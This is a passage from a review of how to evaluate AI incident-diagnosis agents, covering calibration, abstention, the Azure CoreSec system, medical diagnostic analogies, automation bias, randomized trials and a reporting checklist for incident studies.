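A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. The first agent is better at thresholds below 50%, and the second is better above that. If needless rollbacks do almost no harm, the company does best by rolling back every time without using either agent.

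The weight on false positives is the loss from a wrong action divided by the benefit of a right one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that medical researchers usually can't measure either quantity. Companies may be able to estimate them more easily because their incident records contain times. But those estimates still assume that engineers resolve incidents faster when they follow correct diagnoses, which a company has to test separately.

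### Stated confidence

Many agents state a confidence with each diagnosis. If that confidence were reliable, an engineer could compare it directly with the threshold. *PACE-LM* (2023), an early attempt to produce such figures for cloud incidents, used GPT-4 to estimate the confidence of each predicted root cause.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To test this, evaluators group diagnoses by stated confidence and calculate the share that is correct in each group.

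| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | ±8 points |
| 75% | 60 | 36 | 60% | ±12 points |
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | ±15 points |

This agent is overconfident. An engineer with a threshold of 67% would act on the diagnoses in the middle row and lose an average of 6 minutes each time. The gap in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

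Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each group. Here it is 13 percentage points. An agent could reduce it to zero by stating 68%, its overall accuracy, for every diagnosis, but its confidence would then be useless for deciding which diagnoses to trust. Evaluators therefore also need to measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones.

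The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. This agent scores 0.221, slightly worse than the 0.218 it would get by always stating 68%. If the company replaced the agent's three stated figures with 80%, 60% and 50%, the score would improve to 0.202, so the agent's confidence did contain useful information even though the stated percentages were wrong.

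Coding agents have shown much larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and then asked each model how likely a finished solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, but its true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Newer models may do better.

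Discrimination was poor too. Given a randomly chosen successful solution and a randomly chosen failed one, the three models' confidence scores ranked the successful one higher 51 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. Rescaling its original estimates reduced the error to 0.01, but rescaling can't improve discrimination, so an engineer still wouldn't have known which solutions to check.

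Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

A diagnosis agent's confidence should be about the final diagnosis. An agent can be 99% sure that a log contains refused connections and still be wrong about what caused them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents in general. It compares the confidence stated at each step with whether the whole task succeeds, because several steps may be reasonable at any point.

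Better results are possible when a system chooses from a fixed list of causes. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in small connected devices. Before recalibration, the predictions it made with about 95% confidence were right about 91% of the time, and recalibration closed most of the gap. Getting enough data is difficult for incident agents. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that every labelled example requires an expensive run and a human judgment. A company that divided 60 labelled incidents into six confidence groups would have an average of ten in each.

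*From Sensors to Silicon* also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible causes instead of one. The developers score candidate causes on past incidents, find the cut-off that would have included the true cause in, for example, 90% of them, and apply it to new incidents. If the new incidents resemble the old ones, the sets should contain the true cause about 90% of the time. Raising the target from 90% to 99% increased the average set from 1.22 to 2.10 candidates for single faults and from 1.68 to 3.85 for combined faults. An answer such as Kiro's "either a production bug or capacity scaling" would be more useful if the engineer knew how often such pairs included the true cause.

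### Abstention and coverage

An agent can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the agent in the calibration example gives a diagnosis only when its stated confidence is 95%. It diagnoses half of the incidents and is right on 80% of those. If it also answers at 75%, it diagnoses 80% of incidents and is right on 72.5% of them. If it always answers, it is right on 68%.

A vendor could therefore raise an agent's advertised accuracy from 68% to 80% without improving any of its diagnoses. An accuracy figure means little without the agent's coverage, which is the share of incidents it answers. At 80% accuracy and 50% coverage, this agent correctly diagnoses only 40% of all incidents. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industry, recommends reporting calibration, coverage and the error rate among answered cases as main results.

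Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) excludes system errors, since an agent that crashes has not decided anything. It also excludes cases where an agent takes a consequential action and mentions its doubts afterwards. Under this rule, an incident diagnosis agent that rolls back a release and then reports that the evidence was weak has not abstained.

Abstention is hard to test on ordinary incidents because evaluators may not know whether the evidence was sufficient to identify the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) addresses this with constructed pairs of failures in AI agents' own workflows. The two failures in a pair have different causes but leave the same visible evidence, so naming a single cause is a guess, even if it is correct. When five leading models were told to check whether the evidence supported a single cause, the rate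 of unsupported answers fell by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of them. The other two still named a cause in every case. A company should therefore test whether its own agent follows an instruction to abstain.

### CoreSec at Azure

The most extensive report on abstention in incident diagnosis is *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026). It describes CoreSec, which uses fixed rules rather than a language model to identify the cable or switch responsible for a network incident in Microsoft Azure's datacenters. An earlier system added up weighted warning signals for each component and selected the one with the highest total. Because a large network always contains minor faults, that system named a component even when the network had not caused the incident, and 18 to 22% of its results were false positives.

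CoreSec instead gives each source of evidence one of four roles. For a cable between a server and its switch, the roles work as follows:

- *Requisite:* Without a fresh reading of whether the server detects a signal on the cable, CoreSec abstains on the cable.
- *Sufficient:* A report that an application could not reach the network is enough to blame the cable.
- *Required:* The count of corrupted data must be consistent with a fault, but can't establish one alone.
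- *Optional:* Recent software events on the switch can support a conclusion but can't decide it.

Five sets of such rules run in parallel, each for a different type of component, and further rules combine the results. If at least two thirds of the switches below a larger switch look unhealthy, as 33 of 47 did in one case, CoreSec identifies the larger one as the cause. The system repeats the analysis every five minutes for 16 minutes and abstains if it still lacks enough evidence. When it abstains, it blocks automatic repairs and sends engineers a list of the missing and conflicting signals. Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that they prefer this to a confident wrong answer, which takes them about 20 minutes to disprove.

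Over three years, CoreSec processed 712,345 incidents in more than 60 regions. False positives fell below 1%. The abstention rate fell from 10% in the first quarter to 1.5% in the latest six months, mainly because developers added new sources of evidence. Missing telemetry caused about 60% of abstentions, and conflicting signals caused about 39%. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a false negative, so abstaining on hard cases can't improve CoreSec's reported results.

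Abstention alone can't explain the improvement. Even if every abstention replaced a wrong answer, abstaining on 1.5% of incidents could remove at most 1.5 of the roughly 20 percentage points of false positives. The rest of the improvement must come from better evidence, better rules for combining it, or errors in the measurement.

Measurement error is a real possibility because the recorded causes come from engineers' reviews, and Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge that the reviewers could see CoreSec's answer. Reviewers corrected that answer only about four times a year, out of more than 200,000 attributions, perhaps partly because they rarely questioned it. Gaikwad and Pandey also measured the old system's error rate before CoreSec existed, so the two systems did not diagnose the same incidents. They point to outcomes that do not depend on the reviewers' labels, such as an 80% fall in repairs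 triggered by mistake. These outcomes make a substantial improvement plausible but don't confirm an error rate below 1%.

CoreSec's rules suit a network with a regular structure and a short list of possible causes. A language model that investigates varied software failures would need another way to decide when it has enough evidence. Its abstentions could still be as informative as CoreSec's. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the observed facts, the uncertain inferences and the checks that would distinguish between the remaining explanations. An engineer could start from such a record.

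### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical tests can also produce no usable result. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study* tested a drug that slows the heart to make CT scans clearer. In one group, doctors could assess the scans of only 31 of the 50 patients. Among those 31, the scan detected all 14 patients with heart disease, a sensitivity of 100%. But it correctly classified only 26 of all 50 patients, or 52%.

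Researchers can leave inconclusive results out or count them as errors, and the second method is called intention to diagnose. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) compared these methods on 26 studies of heart scans. Sensitivity was 98.0% and specificity 87.4% when unreadable scans were left out, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% when they were counted as errors.

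Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting unreadable scans as errors to avoid overstating accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that this understates the test's accuracy if scans are unreadable for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown, such as an accidental blur. An agent's abstentions are rarely accidental, since it should abstain on incidents it would probably get wrong. Leaving abstentions out of the score will therefore usually make the agent look better than it would if it had to answer everything.

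Suppose an agent can answer yes, no or "unclear" when asked whether a deployment caused an incident. A table with a third row for "unclear" avoids having to choose how to count those answers.

| | A deployment caused it | Something else caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 50 |
| Unclear | 60 | 70 |
| No | 20 | 580 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

If we exclude the unclear answers, sensitivity and specificity are both about 92%. If we count them as errors, sensitivity is 73% and specificity is 83%. The table also shows that an unclear answer is evidence of a deployment cause. The agent gives this answer in 20% of deployment-caused incidents and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises the probability of a deployment cause from 30% to 46%. This may be because bad releases sometimes break the monitoring too. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reserves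 the term "indeterminate" for results with a likelihood ratio of 1, which leave the probability unchanged.

### Perfect scores on small tests

All of these figures are uncertain when the test set is small. Three of the models that Dhatri C and Yashwanth tested on TraceRoot repaired all five incidents. An agent with a true success rate of q would do this with probability q⁵. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for q is 48%, the rate at which a perfect score on five incidents has only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit rises to 84% for 21 successes in 21 cases, and reaching 95% takes 72 successes in a row.

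The other three models each repaired one of the five incidents, which is compatible with a true repair rate from 0.5% to 72%. Comparing two models on the same incidents gives somewhat more information. A model with five successes and a model with one differ on four incidents, all in favour of the first. If two models were equally good and differed on four incidents, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that one of them won all four. The split between the two groups of models makes a real difference more likely, but all the models faced the same five incidents.

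A score may also be based on only part of the test set. If an agent answers yes in 34 of 100 incidents and is right in 27 of those, its positive predictive value is 79%. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points because only the 34 yes answers count toward this figure.

### Repeated runs

Running an agent several times on each incident measures a different kind of uncertainty from testing it on more incidents. The diagnosis program that Su and colleagues ran five times per fault passed 76% of its runs because it always succeeded on 16 faults and always failed on the other 5. Another program could get the same score by having a 76% chance of success on every fault. Rerunning that program after a failure would often work, but no number of reruns would have made the first program succeed on the five faults it failed.

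The two kinds of variation combine in a simple formula. Let B be the variance of the success rate between incidents, W the average variance between runs on the same incident, n the number of incidents and k the number of runs on each:

Variance of the average score = B / n + W / (n × k)

More runs per incident reduce only the second term. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all incidents and a 50% chance on the other half, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. Five runs on each of 20 incidents give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. One run on each of 100 incidents takes the same number of investigations and gives a margin of about 9. Evaluators still need some repeated runs to learn how consistent the agent is.

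Five runs per incident could give this agent three very different scores. It succeeds in 70% of individual runs. At least one of the five runs succeeds on 98% of incidents, and all five succeed on only 31%. The 70% applies to an engineer who starts one investigation. The 98% would be useful only if the engineer could recognize a correct report among the five.

When an agent also proposes a repair, it is sometimes possible to check automatically which of its attempts worked. *ORCA* (2026), a system that repairs faulty services and checks its own patches, treats the number of exploratory runs as a setting and examines how it affects repairs and cost. If a reliable test can reject bad patches, the chance that at least one attempt works is a fair measure of the whole system, as long as the evaluator reports the cost of all the attempts. A written diagnosis has no such test, so an engineer who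 receives five reports naming three different causes still has to investigate.

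## From accurate diagnosis to better incident response

A correct diagnosis is useful only if someone acts differently because of it. Suppose an agent names the right cause in 80 of 100 incidents. In 25 of those 80, the engineers have already found the cause when the report arrives. In another 20, they don't read the report or don't believe it. In 15 more, they believe it but would have rolled back the latest release anyway. The agent is 80% accurate but has changed what the engineers did in only 20 incidents, and the service may not have recovered sooner in every one of those.

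Medicine has examples of this gap. In South Korea, widespread ultrasound screening was very good at finding thyroid cancers. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that doctors diagnosed the disease 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, but deaths from it had hardly changed. Most of the extra tumours would probably never have harmed the patients.

### Six levels of efficacy

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) divides the value of a medical scan into six levels. The incident column in this table is an inference from the paper's definitions.

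| Level | Medical imaging | Incident diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The image is sharp enough to read | The telemetry is complete, and the agent's queries work and finish in time |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Readers of the image detect the disease | The agent names the recorded cause |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The doctor revises the suspected diagnosis | The engineer revises the suspected cause |
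| 4. Management | The doctor changes the treatment plan | The engineer rolls back a different release or pages a different team |
| 5. Outcome | The patient does better | The service recovers sooner or fewer customers are affected |
| 6. Society | The benefits justify the costs | The gains exceed the cost of the agent, its telemetry and its mistakes, including costs to customers |

Fryback and Thornbury argue that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. The claim of necessity fits incidents less well, since agents in SREGym often repaired a system after a wrong diagnosis.

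Researchers can measure level 3 by asking people what they think before and after they see a result. In the early 1970s, a University of Michigan group tried this with X-rays of the urinary tract. Doctors gave their diagnoses and how certain they were, but balked at writing a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray. An on-call engineer might find it just as artificial to write a plan before opening a report that is already on the ticket. Engineers would probably be more willing to write a single line naming the most likely cause.

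Most evidence about medical tests comes from the lower levels. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 review of tests for infectious diseases, explains that trials before a test's launch mostly cover levels 1 and 2, and that this evidence may not satisfy the insurers who decide whether to pay for the test. Among medical AI products, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 on the market. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US regulator had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

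### Evidence grades and the audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about incident systems by the setting it comes from.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | How accurate systems are relative to each other |
| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed offline | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with the benefit of hindsight |
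| E3 | A deployment, user study or silent trial | That people use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether recovery improved, and at what cost |

The grades describe where the evidence comes from, while the six levels describe which effect a study measured. For example, a company could randomly show a diagnosis to half of its engineers and record only whether they clicked on it. This would be a controlled comparison in production, but it would not qualify as E4 because it would not measure recovery.

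A grade also applies only to the component that the researchers tested. RCACopilot, for example, has a data collector that runs in production. Its developers evaluated the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents, so the collector's deployment is not evidence that the diagnoses help.

Zhao and colleagues used these grades to audit 22 published systems built on language models. They graded each system by the most it did during its evaluation without a new human decision. Fourteen systems only gave advice. Six chose their own queries but could not change anything. Kiro's agent works the same way. None made changes that a human had approved case by case, and two made changes on their own within set limits.

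Neither of those two has E4 evidence. Nissist, which carries out steps from troubleshooting guides, was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym's results, can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it only on interactive benchmarks. Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation.

Narya has the only E4 result in Zhao and colleagues' wider review. It is an older system that predicts failures and protects virtual machines by choosing from a short list of preventive actions. Its developers compared outcomes in production over 15 months, which was feasible partly because the list was short and software could measure the results automatically.

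The audit covers published research and excludes marketing claims, so it probably understates how much authority agents have in practice. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google agent, AI Operator, that handles minor incidents on its own and needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. In December 2026, NeuBird introduced a product in which its agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026). That report is an interview with a NeuBird executive, not a study of results.

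Google has also published the nearest thing to E4 evidence for a diagnosis agent. Its engineers ran an A/B test of AI-generated incident hypotheses, which give the person on call one likely cause and steps to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the mean time to mitigate an incident fell by 10%. This level 5 result is modest and believable, but they don't give the number of incidents, a margin of error, the method of assignment or any figures on harm, so readers can't judge how reliable the result is.

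The same paper credits Google's AI-generated investigation dashboards with a reduction of roughly 44% "for supported incidents", but doesn't describe a comparison. The supported incidents may be the familiar ones that engineers resolve quickly anyway. Vendors' figures can be even harder to interpret. AWS writes that customers and partners reported "up to 75% lower MTTR" (mean time to resolve) during the preview of its DevOps agent, but that figure describes the best case, not the typical one.

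### When engineers believe a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

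In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes a similar risk from his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess a conversation for every new word. When the cache fails, the servers must redo that work, and a graph shows the number of requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude would look at the graph and report that demand had risen, so the service needed more servers. Palcuie says he corrected this diagnosis six or seven times. He recognises the pattern because he has seen the failure so often, but he expects a new colleague to be swayed immediately.

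A wrong diagnosis of this kind does more damage than no diagnosis. The engineers spend time adding servers while the cache stays broken, and the extra servers may hide the symptom for a while.

Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for diagnoses that engineers accept after very little review or without opening the evidence. They recommend calibrated confidence, an interface that makes engineers view the evidence, and an easy way to escalate. These suggestions are sensible, but they need testing too, because engineers who have to click through the evidence on every ticket may soon start clicking without reading it.

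People can also ignore good advice. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. When the researchers used the model alone, it scored about 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

### First-hand accounts from Anthropic and Kiro

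Palcuie also describes an investigation in which Claude changed his response. On New Year's Eve, a growing number of requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing. Claude traced the errors to a bug in image processing, then noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude looked up when those accounts were created and found about 4,000 similar ones, most of which had never sent a request. It concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug report without Claude, instead of calling in the team that handles account abuse.

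Claude had an effect at two of the six levels, changing both his thinking and his plan. A test that scored only the cause of the errors would have missed this, because "a bug in image processing" was already a correct answer.

Somarouthu describes an alarm at Kiro that looked like a capacity problem affecting an entire model. The agent matched every error to the server group that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two groups. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. He writes that an engineer could have done the same analysis, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a smaller example. An engineer asked Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that the tests had disappeared when a feature was switched on that morning.

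These are first-hand accounts, not controlled studies, by people who build or sell the systems and who chose which incidents to describe. Nobody knows what would have happened without the agent. The time Kiro's agent took to diagnose the stalled streams, for instance, does not include the time it took to get customers' streams working again. The accounts still show how an agent can help or mislead, so they can help researchers decide what to measure. Palcuie's is more informative because he describes failures in detail and says that Claude could not replace his team's on-call engineers.

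### What engineers and models get right together

Engineers and agents could do better together if they make different mistakes. Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARFBench*, using the graphs that engineers read during incidents. They wrote 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 sets of measurements from 63 real incidents at Datadog. The easiest questions ask whether a graph contains an anomaly. Others ask when it began, how large it was or which component it affected, and the hardest ask whether anomalies in two graphs are related and which came first. A model that could read the engineers' discussion of the incident proposed the answers, and the researchers checked them.

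GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, and a specialised model that the researchers built scored 63.9%. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 45.1%. Two experts in monitoring data averaged 72.7%, but they answered only a random quarter of the questions (188). GPT-5 answered 130 of those 188 correctly, or 69.1%. The experts' lead on the same questions was less than four percentage points, compared with ten when GPT-5's score on the full set is used.

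The mistakes did differ. Both experts were wrong on 23 questions, and GPT-5 was right on 11 of these. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert and a model would together score 87.2% if a perfect judge always picked the right answer whenever either had given it. (They name GPT-5 as the model in one place and their own model in another.)

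Two comparisons weaken that figure as evidence for teamwork. At least one of the two experts was right on 165 of the 188 questions (87.8%), so a second human would have added as much as the model did. With a perfect judge, even a partner who chose at random would have brought the pair's score to about 79%.

In practice, engineers have to decide for themselves whether their own answer or the model's is right. For an average expert working with GPT-5, the published figures imply roughly 34 questions that only the expert answered correctly and 27 that only the model did. An expert who always ignored the model would get 34 of these 61 right, so the model helps only if the expert picks the right answer in more than 56% of them. Picking correctly in three quarters of them would raise the expert's overall score from 73% to about 79%, well short of the 87% possible by picking correctly every time.

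These results are already dated. In April 2026, Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* listed the same models as the paper, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In July, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, still gave 63.9% as the best score. Much stronger models have appeared since. If they now read graphs better than experts do, it will be more useful to ask how often an engineer should overrule them.

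### Silent trials and paired comparisons

A company that wants to give an agent more authority can start by running it on live incidents, recording when it makes each finding but hiding the findings from the engineers. This avoids the hindsight in tests on past incidents and shows whether a correct diagnosis would have come early enough to matter. In the Grafana Labs incident, the assistant found the cause 20 minutes before the engineers did, so showing them its answer could have saved at most 20 minutes, even if they had believed it immediately.

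A silent trial can't show whether engineers would have believed the agent's diagnosis. The agent also benefits from the engineers' work, because each fix they try changes the telemetry it reads. If they restart a database and the errors continue, the agent can rule out some explanations without having suggested the restart.

Paired comparisons are an efficient way to choose between two agents. Suppose both run silently on the same 200 incidents. Both are right on 130, only the first is right on 30, only the second is right on 14, and both are wrong on 26. Their accuracies are 80% and 72%. The margin of error on the eight-point gap is about 6.4 points, so the first agent is probably better. If each agent had diagnosed a separate set of 200 incidents with the same accuracies, the margin would have been 8.3 points and the gap could have been due to chance.

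An engineer who has resolved an incident already knows its cause, so a study that compares engineers with and without an agent needs a crossover design. Half of the engineers work on saved incident A with the agent and on incident B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Such a study can measure levels 3 and 4, though the engineers don't face the pressure or fatigue of a live incident.

### Randomized trials

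Only a trial on live incidents can show whether an agent improves recovery. The simplest method is to randomly decide, as each incident opens, whether the engineers will see the agent's report. The company then compares recovery across all incidents in the two groups, including those in which the agent abstained or the engineers ignored its report. Excluding those incidents would measure only the benefit of reports that engineers found convincing, rather than the overall benefit of having the agent.

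One outage can generate dozens of tickets, so the company should randomize by outage rather than by ticket. Engineers may also apply what they learn from the agent's reports to incidents where they don't see a report, which would make the agent look less useful than it is.

Randomizing whole teams reduces this problem but provides less information, because incidents within a team resemble each other. If each team has m incidents and the correlation between them is ρ, the trial is worth as much as one with this many independent incidents:

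Effective number = total incidents / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 20 teams each handle 30 incidents and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.05, the 600 incidents provide about as much statistical information as 245 independent ones. A company that plans to give the agent to everyone can still learn from the rollout if it randomly chooses which teams get the agent first.

A trial takes longer when the effect is smaller. Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of 1 on a natural-log scale, so that about two thirds fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, the company needs about 1,400 incidents in each group, which takes almost three years at 1,000 incidents a year. Detecting a 44% reduction takes only about 47 in each group, or roughly five weeks. Google can measure a 10% improvement because it has so many incidents, but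 most companies could not.

Zhao and colleagues recommend initially limiting agents that make changes themselves to narrow, reversible actions on a small part of production. Google's agents similarly begin by proposing actions for human approval, and they gain autonomy for specific situations after sustained success when measured against expert-verified answers. This is a demanding test of accuracy, but it reaches only level 2 because matching what an expert did does not prove that the service recovered faster.

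### Choosing the outcome

Mean time to mitigate is the usual outcome measure, but it can rise when an agent fixes minor problems early. Suppose a company has 80 minor incidents that last 10 minutes each and 20 major ones that last two hours each. The mean is 32 minutes. If an agent fixes 60 of the minor problems before anyone opens an incident, the mean over the remaining 40 incidents rises to 65 minutes, even though the total time falls from 3,200 minutes to 2,600.

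A trial should therefore also report the total harm to customers, such as the number of failed requests, counted from the start of the problem and not from the first alert. Other useful measures are the hours engineers spend, the number of people woken at night, needless or harmful actions, and problems that return within a month. The company should choose the main measure before the trial begins. If the agent has no effect and the six measures are independent, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

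### Rare severe incidents

An agent's average results are a poor guide to how it will perform in the incidents that matter most. It could save a few minutes on every minor incident and still cause a disastrous one. A company with five severe outages a year has too few to run a trial on them.

Suppose each good automated action saves 20 minutes of downtime, and each disastrous one adds 10,000 minutes. The agent adds more downtime than it saves if disasters are more frequent than about one in 500 actions (0.2%). Observing 300 actions without a disaster is not enough to rule this out, since an agent with a disaster rate of 1% would complete 300 actions without one about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% with the same confidence takes 1,500 actions without a disaster.

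Companies can learn faster by counting near misses, such as dangerous actions that a safety check blocked, and by injecting severe faults into test systems. They can also limit the damage any one action can do. At Google, a separate program checks each action an agent proposes, using a dry run among other checks, and sends it to an engineer if the risk looks high. Engineers can also stop all agents at once. These limits reduce the evidence a company needs, because it no longer has to show that the agent never makes a dangerous choice.

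Another risk could take years to appear. Palcuie worries that engineers who no longer handle easy incidents will lose their skills, or never acquire them, and will be unprepared for a severe outage that the model can't handle. A three-month trial would measure the time saved on easy incidents but would be too short to detect this harm. A company could check for it with regular drills in which engineers work without the agent.

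### Whether trials are too slow

Many developers would object that an agent changes every few weeks, so the results of a long trial would describe a system that no longer exists. They would be right that a three-year trial of one fixed version is pointless. Kiro's agent, for example, changes with every stored correction.

But a trial can test the practice of giving engineers whatever version is current, instead of one fixed version. As a standing policy, a company could withhold the agent's reports from a random 10% of minor incidents and compare them with the other minor incidents each quarter. The result would average over several versions and could hide one bad release, so the company would still need to run each new version on a standard set of incidents before using it. A reduction of 44%, as large as those vendors advertise, would take only weeks to detect.

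The objection is stronger against trials of small improvements at small companies. These companies may have to rely on other people's trials and check that their own engineers use the agent much as the engineers in those trials did. This seems acceptable for an agent that only reads data and gives advice. An agent that can delete data should have to meet a higher standard. It should be tested even if it changes quickly, and quick changes are a reason to limit its permissions.

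Zhao and colleagues also treat any increase in the agent's authority as reversible. If engineers start to overrule it more often, or its telemetry changes, the agent goes back to running silently until new tests justify restoring its permissions.

### A reporting list for incident studies

Medical researchers have checklists that help readers find the weaknesses in an accuracy study. STARD 2015 lists what authors should report. Its 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds details about the data, the AI system, its evaluation, and whether it works less well for some groups. Readers use QUADAS-2, from 2011, to judge the risk of bias in four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. QUADAS-C extends it to comparisons between tests.

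None of these tools was written for incident agents. The list below adapts their main questions, and its last row goes beyond accuracy.

| What to report | The error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The agent's intended use and permissions | Applying a score for advice to an agent that acts |
| How incidents were chosen, with the numbers eligible, excluded and attempted | Spectrum bias |
| The definition of a cause and the level of detail required | Comparing scores for different target conditions |
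| The model, harness, tools, data access and test date | Crediting a current agent with an older one's results |
| Any overlap between test incidents and training data or stored lessons | Contamination |
| Who established each cause, and whether they had seen the agent's answer | Incorporation bias |
| How many incidents have no recorded cause, and why | Verification bias |
| The grading rule, and the judge's error rates for each agent | Grading errors that favour one agent |
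| Abstentions, refusals and unfinished runs | Accuracy inflated by leaving out hard cases |
| Results by type of incident and by team | Failures hidden by an average |
| The number of separate incidents, runs on each, and margins of error | Mistaking luck or repetition for evidence |
| When the diagnosis arrived, what engineers did with it and how the service fared | Mistaking accuracy for benefit |

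A study can still be biased even if its report fills in every row of the table, because disclosing a flaw doesn't correct the score. Reports of randomized trials need further details, such as how incidents were assigned and how many engineers ignored the assignment. Under CONSORT-AI, the medical guideline for trials of AI systems, reports should also describe how people and the system worked together and what mistakes the system made.
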